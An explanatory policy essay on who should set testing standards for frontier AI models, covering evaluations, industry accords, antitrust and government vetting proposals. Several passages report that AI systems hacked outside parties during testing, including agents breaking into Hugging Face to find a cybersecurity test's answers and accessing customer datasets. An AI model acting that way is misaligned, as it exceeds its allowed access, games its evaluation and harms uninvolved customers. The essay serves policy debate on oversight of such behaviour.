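# Who should set the standards for testing frontier AI models: companies or governments

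## What it means to set a standard for testing a frontier model

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers test them for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon, and test the safeguards meant to keep users from accessing those abilities. A few governments and independent organisations also run tests. These testers have no shared standard for how to run a test, what counts as a pass, or what a developer has to do after a failure. Companies, officials and researchers disagree about who should write one, partly because they use the word "standard" for several different things.

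### Models, evaluations and standards

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the term "frontier" to general-purpose models and systems that trail the state of the art by no more than a year on a broad set of benchmarks. An unchanged model therefore leaves the category as newer ones overtake it. The paper defines the frontier by capability rather than computing power or research spending, because capability bears more directly on risk. This is sensible but awkward in practice, since the purpose of testing is to find out what a model can do, and an office choosing which models to test needs a simpler indicator beforehand. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, suggested using the amount of computing power that went into training, but conceded that this could miss risky systems.

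An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written for a group of nine countries and the European Union, treats an evaluation as a set of tasks that testers give to a model, but Brundage and colleagues also count tests of the organisation that runs the model. A company that keeps its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on a poorly guarded server could do well on every test of the model but badly on tests of the organisation.

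An evaluation standard is an agreed written rule for how testers run, score and report an evaluation, and sometimes for what result is acceptable. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI auditing, uses "standards" to mean a detailed and mutually agreed account of what counts as "safe and secure enough". Government testers have so far written something much more modest. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 draft from the US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers one type of test, the automated benchmark, and acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The International Network's guide leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope. People who call for "testing standards" may therefore want different things, either a shared procedure for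 running tests or a limit that no released model may exceed.

Safety is also distinct from security. Safety concerns the harm a model may do or enable, by accident or through misuse. Security concerns the protection of the model, and of the systems it touches, against theft, tampering and intrusion. Hacking makes the two easy to confuse. A test of whether a model could break into a bank's network is a safety test, although its subject is computer security. If the model escapes the test environment and gets into another company's servers, that is also a security failure. Institutions' names don't always follow this distinction. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, yet one of its early priorities, the misuse of models for chemical, biological and cyber attacks, is a safety matter on these definitions.

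### Four kinds of written rule

A formal technical standard comes from a recognised standards body, which in Europe means CEN, CENELEC or ETSI. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, the Commission requests a standard, experts from industry, academia and civil society draft it, and the Commission reviews the result. If the Commission then lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who complies with it gains a "presumption of conformity", which shifts the burden of proof from the company to the authorities. But the standards now in preparation cover "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as hiring. For general-purpose models, the Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice, which carries no such presumption.

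The procedure is also slow. CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee in June 2021 and expected to publish their first harmonised standards in 2026. NIST has tried to speed up the American equivalent by preparing "zero drafts", which are early texts for standards bodies to start from. It chose AI testing as one of the first two topics.

An industry best practice is voluntary advice. Examples include the NIST draft, the International Network's guide, and the recommendations of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Best practices can become more formal over time. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, aims to help establish practices that "could later inform formal technical standards", but says it does not seek to mandate requirements.

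A company's safety framework is its own published policy on which risks it tests for, its thresholds and its responses. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the nonprofit evaluator METR, these policies provide for tests that draw out a model's full abilities and state the conditions under which the developer would halt development or deployment. The company can revise its framework as its understanding of the risks changes.

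A legal requirement binds a developer whether or not it agrees. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines the American example, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a year after its passage. A law can also take its content from the other kinds of rule, as American states have done. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding ones had stalled, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. The choice between company and government rules is therefore less stark than it sounds, because a legislature may enact what companies already do.

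### The actors

- Developers are the companies that train frontier models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and a commentary in Fortune (2026) places most of the expertise in frontier safety inside them.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's model-testing office, a part of NIST that makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.
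- UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is its British counterpart and has been building a testing team since November 2023.
- Third-party evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, are organisations outside both the developers and the government that test models or check a developer's practices.
- Formal standards bodies, such as CEN in Europe and ISO internationally, write technical standards through committees of experts.
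- Legislatures, such as California's, can make a test compulsory and attach penalties.

After an executive order from President Trump to rename AI "super intelligence", CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order. Most writing about the office uses the old name.

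### Four powers

The question of who sets the standard covers four powers: writing the standard, running the test, checking the tester, and deciding what follows from the result. One body may hold all four, or they may be divided among several. Brundage makes a similar division, arguing that governing frontier AI takes standards, incentives to follow them, and evidence that companies do follow them. Whoever decides what follows from the result supplies the incentives. Providing the evidence involves both running the test and checking the tester, because a test result persuades a sceptic only if the sceptic has some reason to trust the tester.

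The fear of capture, where a rule-making body comes to serve the firms it oversees, is strongest when it comes to writing the standard. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would allow AI companies a role in some functions and bar them from others. They want to keep AI companies' money away from the people who define "safe" and "tested", but would welcome it for shared testing equipment. They would give the testing itself to institutions with a record of public-interest work.

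Testers need access to the model, and when testing is voluntary, that access depends on the company's continued consent. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). Third Way, a US think tank that wants compulsory vetting, objects that companies can withdraw from voluntary testing at any time. Nguyen and colleagues describe access more generally as something companies grant at their discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements.

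Checking the tester is the least developed of the four powers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticizes the fact that safety claims still rest on companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors they choose. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a US nonprofit created in 2002 that inspects and disciplines the firms that audit public companies. The AI version would be private and could revoke a careless auditor's accreditation, but the government would have the final say over its standards.

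Someone must also decide what follows from a test result, which can be anything from a note in a company report to a ban. Under a safety framework, the developer decides. Third Way would bar a model that fails its review from public release. Brundage also lists milder consequences, such as higher insurance premiums or the loss of government contracts. Whoever holds this power without the other three has to rely on someone else's measurements or act without any.

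### An example: testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack

A committee writing a standard for this test must decide which tasks to use, which tools and how many attempts to allow, whether safeguards are on, which group to compare against, what counts as a pass, and who sees the results. Each choice can change whether the same model passes.

For its test tasks, the AI Security Institute has relied heavily on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Scoring is easy because the model either finds the flag or does not. But the institute found that performance varied greatly between areas of hacking, so a weak result in one area is poor evidence of how the model would do in others. It also left open whether new tests should use narrow puzzles like these or longer, more realistic operations.

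Then the committee has to decide what tools the model gets and how many attempts it may make, which can greatly change the result. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with a 5% chance per attempt therefore has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about a 92% chance in fifty. Which figure the committee should emphasize depends on the attacker it has in mind. The fifty-attempt figure better fits an intruder who can retry easily and unnoticed, while the single-attempt figure better fits one whose first mistake sets off an alarm.

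Giving the model tools raises a similar problem. The International Network advises testers to cut off internet access when the task does not need it, because models sometimes look up the answers. But a real attacker would have internet access. The committee also has to limit elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. Testers who adjust their prompts on the same tasks they later score will overstate the model's ability. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping the other 20–30% unseen until the final run.

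Testing a model with its safeguards on measures what an ordinary customer could get out of it, while testing with them off comes closer to measuring what someone could do with stolen weights or after finding a way around the protections. The Network asks testers only to record which they chose and why. But if a model's weights are not public, an outside tester generally needs the developer to supply a version without safeguards, so a standard that calls for one has no force unless someone can make the developer provide it.

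The committee must also decide what to compare the model's score with. It could use the scores of professional hackers, novices, novices with a search engine, or last year's model. If the worry is uplift, meaning how much the model improves people's performance on a harmful task, the committee needs to test people with and without the model. It must then decide how long they get, whether they may go online, and how skilled they should be, since a model that adds little to an expert's work may help a beginner a great deal.

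The pass mark is a different sort of choice from the earlier ones on the list. Before 2025, UK AISI wrote that it aimed to define in advance which results would put a model over a threshold, but that the science was too young for a test to certify a system as safe. In the summer of 2026, Nguyen and colleagues still saw no settled science of frontier assessment. Better science would help, but somebody would still have to judge how much risk the public should bear in return for the model's benefits. Knowing how to hack gives nobody special authority on that, so one could trust engineers with every earlier choice and still want someone else to set the pass mark.

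The last choice is who sees the results. Publishing everything might instruct attackers, but keeping everything secret leaves everyone else to trust the tester. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making ratings public, sharing confidential findings with the developer, and classifying the details of dangerous capabilities. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the announcement did not include the document, the metrics or a start date. Outsiders knew that the framework covered almost exactly the test discussed here, but could not see how it handled the choices above.

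### The three positions

Supporters of company leadership want experienced developers to write the standards, alone or through an industry body, because those developers know the models best. Supporters of government standards would take advice widely but hold that "the final authority to set and enforce standards must be the government's", as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) puts it. Others would divide the work, with private bodies writing standards or running tests under state supervision. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed such a body, modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of US brokerage firms.

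The dispute sharpened in 2026, partly because of a series of summer disclosures that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked outside parties' systems during testing. Taylor (2026) recounts these disclosures in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. Governments and companies had also begun to act. Third Way notes that in June the US government issued an export control directive that targeted Anthropic's model Fable 5. At that month's G7 summit, AI executives offered to share oversight with governments through a common framework for setting standards, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026).

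## The case for letting experienced companies lead

Supporters of company leadership think the people who build frontier models are better placed than officials to decide how to test them. Their most powerful ally is the White House. Its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, and to rely on existing regulators and "industry-led standards". That recommendation was about AI applications in particular sectors, but the administration also wanted to stop states from regulating AI development. It wanted national security agencies to understand frontier models well enough to plan for the dangers, partly by consulting the developers. Under this plan, nobody outside the companies would have had a clear mandate to write binding rules for testing frontier models.

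In an essay for City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, one writer accepts that AI needs regulation but thinks there is "no one in government that can or should try to figure that out", so the companies causing the disruption will have to frame the rules. Congress might later give enforcement powers to a body the industry had designed. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock describe a similar view held by libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer, who would limit government to enforcing existing laws and helping industry regulate itself through "soft law", meaning guidance without legal force.

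The developers mostly want less freedom than this, and are asking for more supervision than the White House has offered them. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework says that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules. Anthropic, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wants developers to have at least one independent evaluator review their tests, with governments and industry setting the standards for evaluators. By July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outside scrutiny of frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). They also proposed bodies that could limit access to models judged too dangerous.

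### Mature companies and immature science

Supporters of this position argue that the leading developers are mature enough to set the standards and that the science of testing is too new for regulators to write into fixed rules. The evidence for the second claim is much better.

In September 2026, President Trump praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen among developers, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. His view has some merit, since the leading companies have published safety frameworks and have more practice at testing frontier models than almost anyone else. But in the summer of 2026 their systems hacked outsiders during testing, the activity these companies would be writing standards for. Companies can also rush excellent testers. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security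 months before its systems broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to company emails that the newspaper saw, executives had called for faster testing.

Companies also vary in maturity. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, pointed out in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". A good standard written by the best-run companies for themselves does not constrain a careless developer who stays outside the group.

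*Governing AI Without Agencies*, by Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, gives the fullest argument for the second claim. He thinks industry self-regulation will become a main way of governing AI in the United States in the near term because the alternatives work badly. Congress is slow and divided, and judges no longer have to defer to a federal agency's reading of an unclear statute. An agency that wrote a detailed testing rule could therefore spend years defending it in court while the models changed. The City Journal essay quotes Gavoor's complaint that "regulatory text ages faster than the technology it purports to discipline".

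Recent experience supports his view. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by the House's AI task force. In October, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that AI capabilities had outpaced several of the practices that developers use to manage risk. Those practices were largely the companies' own, so having companies write them had not kept them up to date either.

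Because the science is immature, a standard should be easy to revise. The details of a test therefore should not be written into a statute, but a government office can also issue guidance and revise it, as NIST has begun to do with its draft on automated benchmarks. Companies have an advantage here only if they revise faster or better. The immaturity of the science also somewhat weakens the argument from developers' experience. If nobody yet knows how to show that a model is safe, then developers have not learned how from experience, and a good result on a company's test is weak evidence of safety, as it would be on a test designed by anyone else.

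### Why developers might write better tests

The most basic argument for company leadership is that developers know their own models best. They know what data went into training, which safeguards they added and how earlier versions failed. Suppose a model refuses to attack a practice network in the cyberattack test described earlier. An outside tester may not be able to tell whether the model could carry out the attack, but the developer can find out by running a version without the safeguards. Trump made a rougher version of this point when he told reporters it was "very hard" for somebody to come and "get into these models" because they are so complex.

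That is a good reason to listen to developers about elicitation, but a weaker reason to defer to them about the harm being tested for. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons also requires knowledge of pathogens and of the people who might use them, and some of that knowledge is secret. The administration seems to have accepted this when it asked for national security agencies to be able to assess frontier capabilities themselves.

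Developers also see each model first. The AI Security Institute notes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A company can test a partly trained model, or one that only its own staff use, long before an outsider normally gets access. If a dangerous ability appears at that stage, a standard that applies only at release comes too late.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, starts from the same fact but reaches a different conclusion. She told Axios that companies have such strong reasons to launch quickly that any test required before release could easily be rushed. Models that the public never sees could also leak or be misused inside the company. She therefore wants the most capable models within each company assessed regularly, perhaps every quarter, along with outside audits and a technically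 capable government agency. Her proposal suggests that developers see a model first because it is on their computers, and that they could give others the same early access.

The argument that companies can act faster is harder to answer. When testers find that a model has looked up the answers, or that every new model scores close to 100%, they need new tasks. A company can write them in weeks without anyone's permission. In 2023, the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, defended the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the Biden administration, arguing that companies and officials could write and refine such commitments much faster than laws. Even the Federation of American Scientists, which worries that voluntary rules carry no enforceable penalty, agrees that they are quick to draft and put into effect. By contrast, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim,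 Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, by which time the models that prompted the bill would be well behind the frontier.

Much of this speed, though, comes from companies acting alone. When several competitors have to agree on a test, each can object to the parts that make its own models look bad. A company can change its own private test quickly, but nobody can use that test to compare its models with another company's. Supporters of company leadership tend to claim both the speed of private tests and the authority of shared ones, and it isn't clear that they can have both.

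In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, Kevin Frazier (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute thinks that a private organisation could update its methods at nearly the pace of model development, and that private bodies may suit research, standard setting, testing and auditing. But he thinks decisions to compel disclosure, punish a developer or suspend a model should stay with a federal agency or wait for its review, so that regulation is "unmistakably governmental where coercion begins". Speed matters a great deal when a test has a flaw, but it matters less, and fair procedure more, when a decision could cost a company billions of dollars.

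Supporters add that companies employ most of the specialists. Frazier told Axios, in *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, that less than 1% of people with doctorates in AI go into government. A government agency writing the rules without such specialists would have to borrow them from the companies or rely on what the companies told it.

Finally, developers bear the commercial cost of failure. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," said Trump, who expected the companies to police each other as a result (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A developer that alarms officials may also lose permission to sell its model,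 as happened to Anthropic in June.

But a company will normally pay for safety only up to the amount of harm it expects to bear itself. Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $50 million in sales and lower the chance of a $20 billion accident by one percentage point. The extra month is worth $200 million to society. If the developer expects to pay for a tenth of the damage, the month is worth only $20 million to the company, and it will release the model on time. Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, had this gap in mind when he complained of unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people". Stronger legal liability would narrow the gap by making the developer pay a larger share, but courts or a legislature would have to provide it.

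Companies have another commercial reason to test well: keeping regulators away. Gavoor observes that firms govern themselves partly to stave off federal or state intervention. *What Hath Anthropic Wrought?*, a post on the policy blog Binary Breakaway, argues that Anthropic could have headed off the June export control by funding a rigorous testing programme when it announced how dangerous its Mythos model was. That is speculation, and the tests might have confirmed the government's fears. The general point is sound, but it is awkward for the White House. If companies regulate themselves because they fear intervention, a promise that Congress will create no new rulemaking body weakens their reason to do so.

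### What the companies have agreed so far

The Frontier Model Forum is the oldest product of company leadership. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced it in July 2023, when CNN (2023) expected lawmakers in the United States and Europe to push for binding rules that autumn. Its founders wanted it to advance technical evaluations and benchmarks and to build a public library of solutions, according to Tech Newsday's *Google, Microsoft form group to create best practices for emerging AI models* (2023). In 2025 the Forum published a series of technical reports on how developers carry out their safety frameworks, including one on assessing dangerous capabilities and one on third-party assessment. The reports are a useful record of what the leading companies consider good practice, but they are not binding. An article in Lawfare nevertheless treats the Forum as a possible foundation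 for a stronger body, because every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to it.

The White House accord has more political weight. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. The accord has four parts:

- Each company adopts internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether the models behave as intended.
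- Staff inside the company watch over the models and have enough authority to stop them from hacking into other systems.
- Independent outsiders audit the company's work.
- An independent committee of the board reviews internal reports on how well the controls are working.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, described it as "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, the Cato Institute's Juan Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered. He had warned the administration in the Washington Examiner against "rigid rules that could smother a fast-moving technology", which the accord avoids.

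The accord came without dates. On 3 December, just over nine weeks later, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what each company has now promised to do:

| Due by | What each company promised |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | A team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
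| 31 December 2026 | An auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | A public plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Internal rules setting a minimum for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | If possible, a compliance review by independent board members |

These deadlines are short by the standards of legislation, and outsiders can check whether they are met. But the promises are still voluntary, and the board meeting is only an aim. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

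A larger gap is that the accord contains no evaluation standard in the sense used here. The January deadline is for minimum *internal* standards, so six companies could all meet it with six different sets of rules. Each company also has to hire its auditor a month before those standards are due. An auditor who arrives early might help to improve them, but will at first have little to audit against. Each company would hold all four of the powers described earlier, writing its own rules, running its own tests, choosing its own checker and deciding what to do about the results. The accord may make individual companies more careful, but customers and officials won't be able to tell from it whether a pass at one company means the same as a pass at another.

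### A standards body run by the industry

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body that would address this gap. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September 2026 and that the idea grew out of Hassabis's July proposal. Later that month, The Information reported the body's tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its founders want it to set rules for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

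The last of these would matter most for the accord. Auditors have a reason to be lenient with a company that chooses and pays them, and a certifying body could counter that by withdrawing the certificates of lenient auditors. It is unclear whether this body would do so, because its founders haven't set out its enforcement powers. The three companies would also be supervising their own auditors.

According to The Information, the companies first planned a body with federal oversight, which depended on an executive order from the White House. The draft order failed to win enough support inside the administration, so the plan for oversight stalled. The authority is therefore independent more because the government failed to agree on a role than because of any principle, and its independence is weak evidence that experienced companies prefer to lead unsupervised.

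The industry does not agree on the plan either. Gold (2026) reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg had advised Trump against it. Two weeks later Zuckerberg signed the accord, under which Meta keeps control of its own standards. As of late September the authority was still a plan. Its founders had considered several well-known people for chief executive and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

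### Small and open-weight developers

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them, who gets to take part and whose interests they protect.

Much of the cost of testing is fixed, because a company needs specialists, computing power and an auditor however few customers it has. A testing programme that costs $20 million a year takes 0.2% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion and 20% at one that earns $100 million. If large companies write the standard, they have little reason to keep these costs down and may gain from raising them.

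Open-weight developers, who publish their models' weights for anyone to download, cannot watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model, as a company that runs its model on its own servers can. A standard that treated monitoring and withdrawal as basic safeguards would suit the companies behind the Standards Authority, whose leading models run on their own servers, but an open-weight developer could not meet it however harmless its model was. There may be good safety reasons for such a rule when a model is very dangerous, but the companies that would benefit commercially from the rule should not decide when those reasons apply.

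One reply is that a frontier standard need not affect most small developers, since it would cover only the most capable models. That would not help a company like Cohere if it wants to compete at the frontier. Frazier suggests having several specialised evaluation bodies compete to develop better methods, and exempting single-purpose models from irrelevant tests. He acknowledges that developers may shop around for the most lenient evaluator, so he would have CAISI set a minimum standard for all of them.

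Government rules can favour incumbents too. The fixed costs exist whoever writes the test, and large companies can afford more lobbyists. The City Journal essay supports self-regulation but warns of capture "by the loudest voices with the deepest pockets". Company-written standards are even more open to this objection, because the incumbents need only agree among themselves. Such agreements between competitors also raise questions under antitrust law.

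### Antitrust law

US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Joint technical standards are common and often lawful, but Gavoor calls antitrust the central legal limit on private governance of AI. The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Publishing a shared method for measuring hacking ability carries fairly little risk. Agreeing to hold back any model that scores above a certain level is riskier, because competitors would be agreeing to keep products off the market. Jointly refusing to do business with a rival that lacked their certificate would be riskier still.

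Public statements could also bring legal trouble. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him, according to The Straits Times. If customers sued the companies, alleging that this support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, their complaint would be about the pace of development rather than testing standards. A victory would therefore not make a shared test unlawful, but it would make companies nervous about letting the test's results delay a release.

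An exemption from antitrust law would remove some of this risk, but not all safety work needs one. Companies can already compare test methods with modest legal risk, whereas a joint commitment to withhold dangerous models is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent. Regulators could take the milder step of issuing guidance on which information companies may share and which agreements officials would not challenge, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

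Gavoor thinks careful design can lower the risk. He recommends transparent procedures, a fair hearing for companies that face a penalty, and strict limits on the information members share. These measures would also partly address Gomez's complaint, since a small developer could see how the body reached a decision and contest it. But they would slow the body down, and speed was one of the main reasons to prefer it to a regulator. Federal supervision would probably offer more protection, because officials would approve the rules competitors drafted. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lost the prospect of that protection when the draft executive order stalled.

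## The case for standards set by governments

Government backing would lower an industry standards body's risk of antitrust suits, but supporters of government standards think the state has much more to offer. They argue that tests protect people who never dealt with the developer, that companies that test thoroughly are at a disadvantage against competitors, and that the public should decide how much danger to accept. Few of them want officials to design every test, and the laws now in force mostly don't require that. Europe and California leave most of the details to the companies, while China has a standard with a numerical pass mark.

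### The public's stake in the test

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made this case early, in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The white paper's two dozen contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. They called self-regulation "an important first step" but doubted that it would be enough. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, people can misuse a model once it is widely available, and a model can spread beyond its developer's control. They wanted governments to set up a process for writing safety standards, make developers disclose what they were building, and enforce the standards, perhaps through licences. Many kinds of participants would write the standards and revise them quickly, so the proposal is more about giving governments authority over the standards than about having officials write them.

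The economic case rests on the premise that developers can harm outsiders. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is a small example. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the intruding agents were seeking the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets. Those customers had not agreed to the experiment and had no say in how OpenAI contained it. They can sue, but a lawsuit works only if someone can trace the damage and the defendant can pay for it. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, the damage might be impossible to trace and too large for the developer to pay for. Supporters of government standards therefore want rules that apply before harm occurs.

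Competition makes the problem worse. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, observes that a company that invests more in safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors it needs for the next model. He notes that Anthropic dropped a safety commitment because, it said, "unilateral commitments" made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* predicts a "race to the bottom" unless enforceable standards apply to everyone.

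Companies can end up rushing their tests even when they would all prefer that everyone test carefully. Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion if both test thoroughly, and $9 billion if both rush, because accidents put some customers off. If only one rushes, it reaches the market first and earns $12 billion, while its rival earns $7 billion. Each company earns more by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush. A rule requiring both to test thoroughly would earn each of them $1 billion more, even before counting any benefit to the public. An executive can therefore sincerely ask for a regulation that the company would not adopt alone.

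That argument supports a binding rule, but it doesn't show that a government should write it. A private agreement with real penalties would also solve the two developers' problem if it were lawful and every serious competitor joined. A government has the advantage when one competitor refuses, because it can make a developer hand over records or supply a model without safeguards, and it can keep an untested model off the market. The White House accord has no such force. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that it leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

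Governments also have the advantage of access to classified information. Intelligence agencies may know which steps usually defeat people who try to make a biological weapon, and they have good reason not to publish it. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), Third Way's case for compulsory vetting, therefore calls for evaluators to consult the intelligence community, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies with relevant classified information. This is a strong argument for government involvement in tests for weapons, and perhaps for hacking. It has little bearing on tests of whether a model answers honestly or follows its instructions, which outsiders can run without classified information.

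The argument from democracy applies more widely. Two engineers may agree that releasing a model would add a one-in-a-thousand chance of a major attack this year but disagree about whether to release it, because they weigh that risk differently against the medical research or cheaper software the model would bring. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* calls such choices questions of value and warns that, under industry regulation alone, "private companies are the ones choosing values for the rest of us". It also considers the companies' technical knowledge indispensable. Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* likewise stresses that AI companies need to make decisions in the public interest.

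A government office can also misjudge the public interest. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want rules that include civil society and give a voice to the people who use AI or are affected by it. They think only legislation can restore Americans' trust in AI. If the right to set the pass mark comes from democratic consent, a legislature has a stronger claim to it than an agency, and an agency that consults the public has a stronger claim than officials who decide in private.

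### Third Way's proposal for compulsory vetting

Sexton's memo, published in August 2026, proposes a plan based on these arguments. Before releasing a frontier model in the United States, a company would have to submit it to an independent evaluation of whether it is safe to release. A model that failed could not go on sale. Evaluators would also test models during development and after release. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get each model before the general public, so they could fix weaknesses it might help attackers find. Any decision to block a model would expire after a set time and be reversible where possible. Sexton also wants evaluations to be as transparent as practicable and light enough not to deter competitors.

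He would accept either of two evaluators. One is CAISI, which has a clear public role, would have relatively easy access to classified information, and sits in the Commerce Department alongside the bureau that runs export controls. The other is private auditors licensed by the government, who might keep up with the industry better and would be more independent of the White House. But the developers would pay these auditors, who could end up approving models without real scrutiny and would have a harder time getting access to classified material. Under either arrangement, Congress would give CAISI a much larger budget and have it develop standard safety procedures for developers.

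Sexton denies that he wants to give the government a standing veto over new models, because "that is already the status quo". His example is the June directive against Anthropic's model Fable 5, which he says was not based on any systematic evaluation. If officials can already stop a release, a law could at least require them to give reasons and treat similar models alike.

That argument is persuasive but incomplete, because the memo sets no threshold for passing. Sexton admits that a finding of safety is "an assessment, not a scientific fact". An evaluator who could block a model without a written threshold would have almost as much discretion as the officials he criticises. The law would make evaluation more regular, but two honest evaluators could still reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The equal treatment he wants would require a written threshold before the first review.

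Two of his other requirements are hard to meet together. A public evaluation lets a developer contest a bad result, but the parts that rest on classified knowledge have to stay secret. A developer might learn only that its model had failed, not which ability had worried the evaluators. One remedy would be to let developers appeal to a judge or technical panel with security clearance, although that would take time.

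OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, so the main sanction in Sexton's plan, blocking a release, would have come too late. The continuous evaluations he proposes might have caught the weak test environment.

### Europe: a legal duty with a negotiated code

The European Union's law goes further than any American state's. According to CSIS, the AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate their risks, report serious incidents, and keep them secure. Developers must also meet the documentation and copyright requirements that apply to all general-purpose models. Like American laws, the Act covers risks including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it also covers harms to society such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. The European Commission's AI Office, which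 supervises these models, can extend the stricter duties to a smaller model that it considers just as risky.

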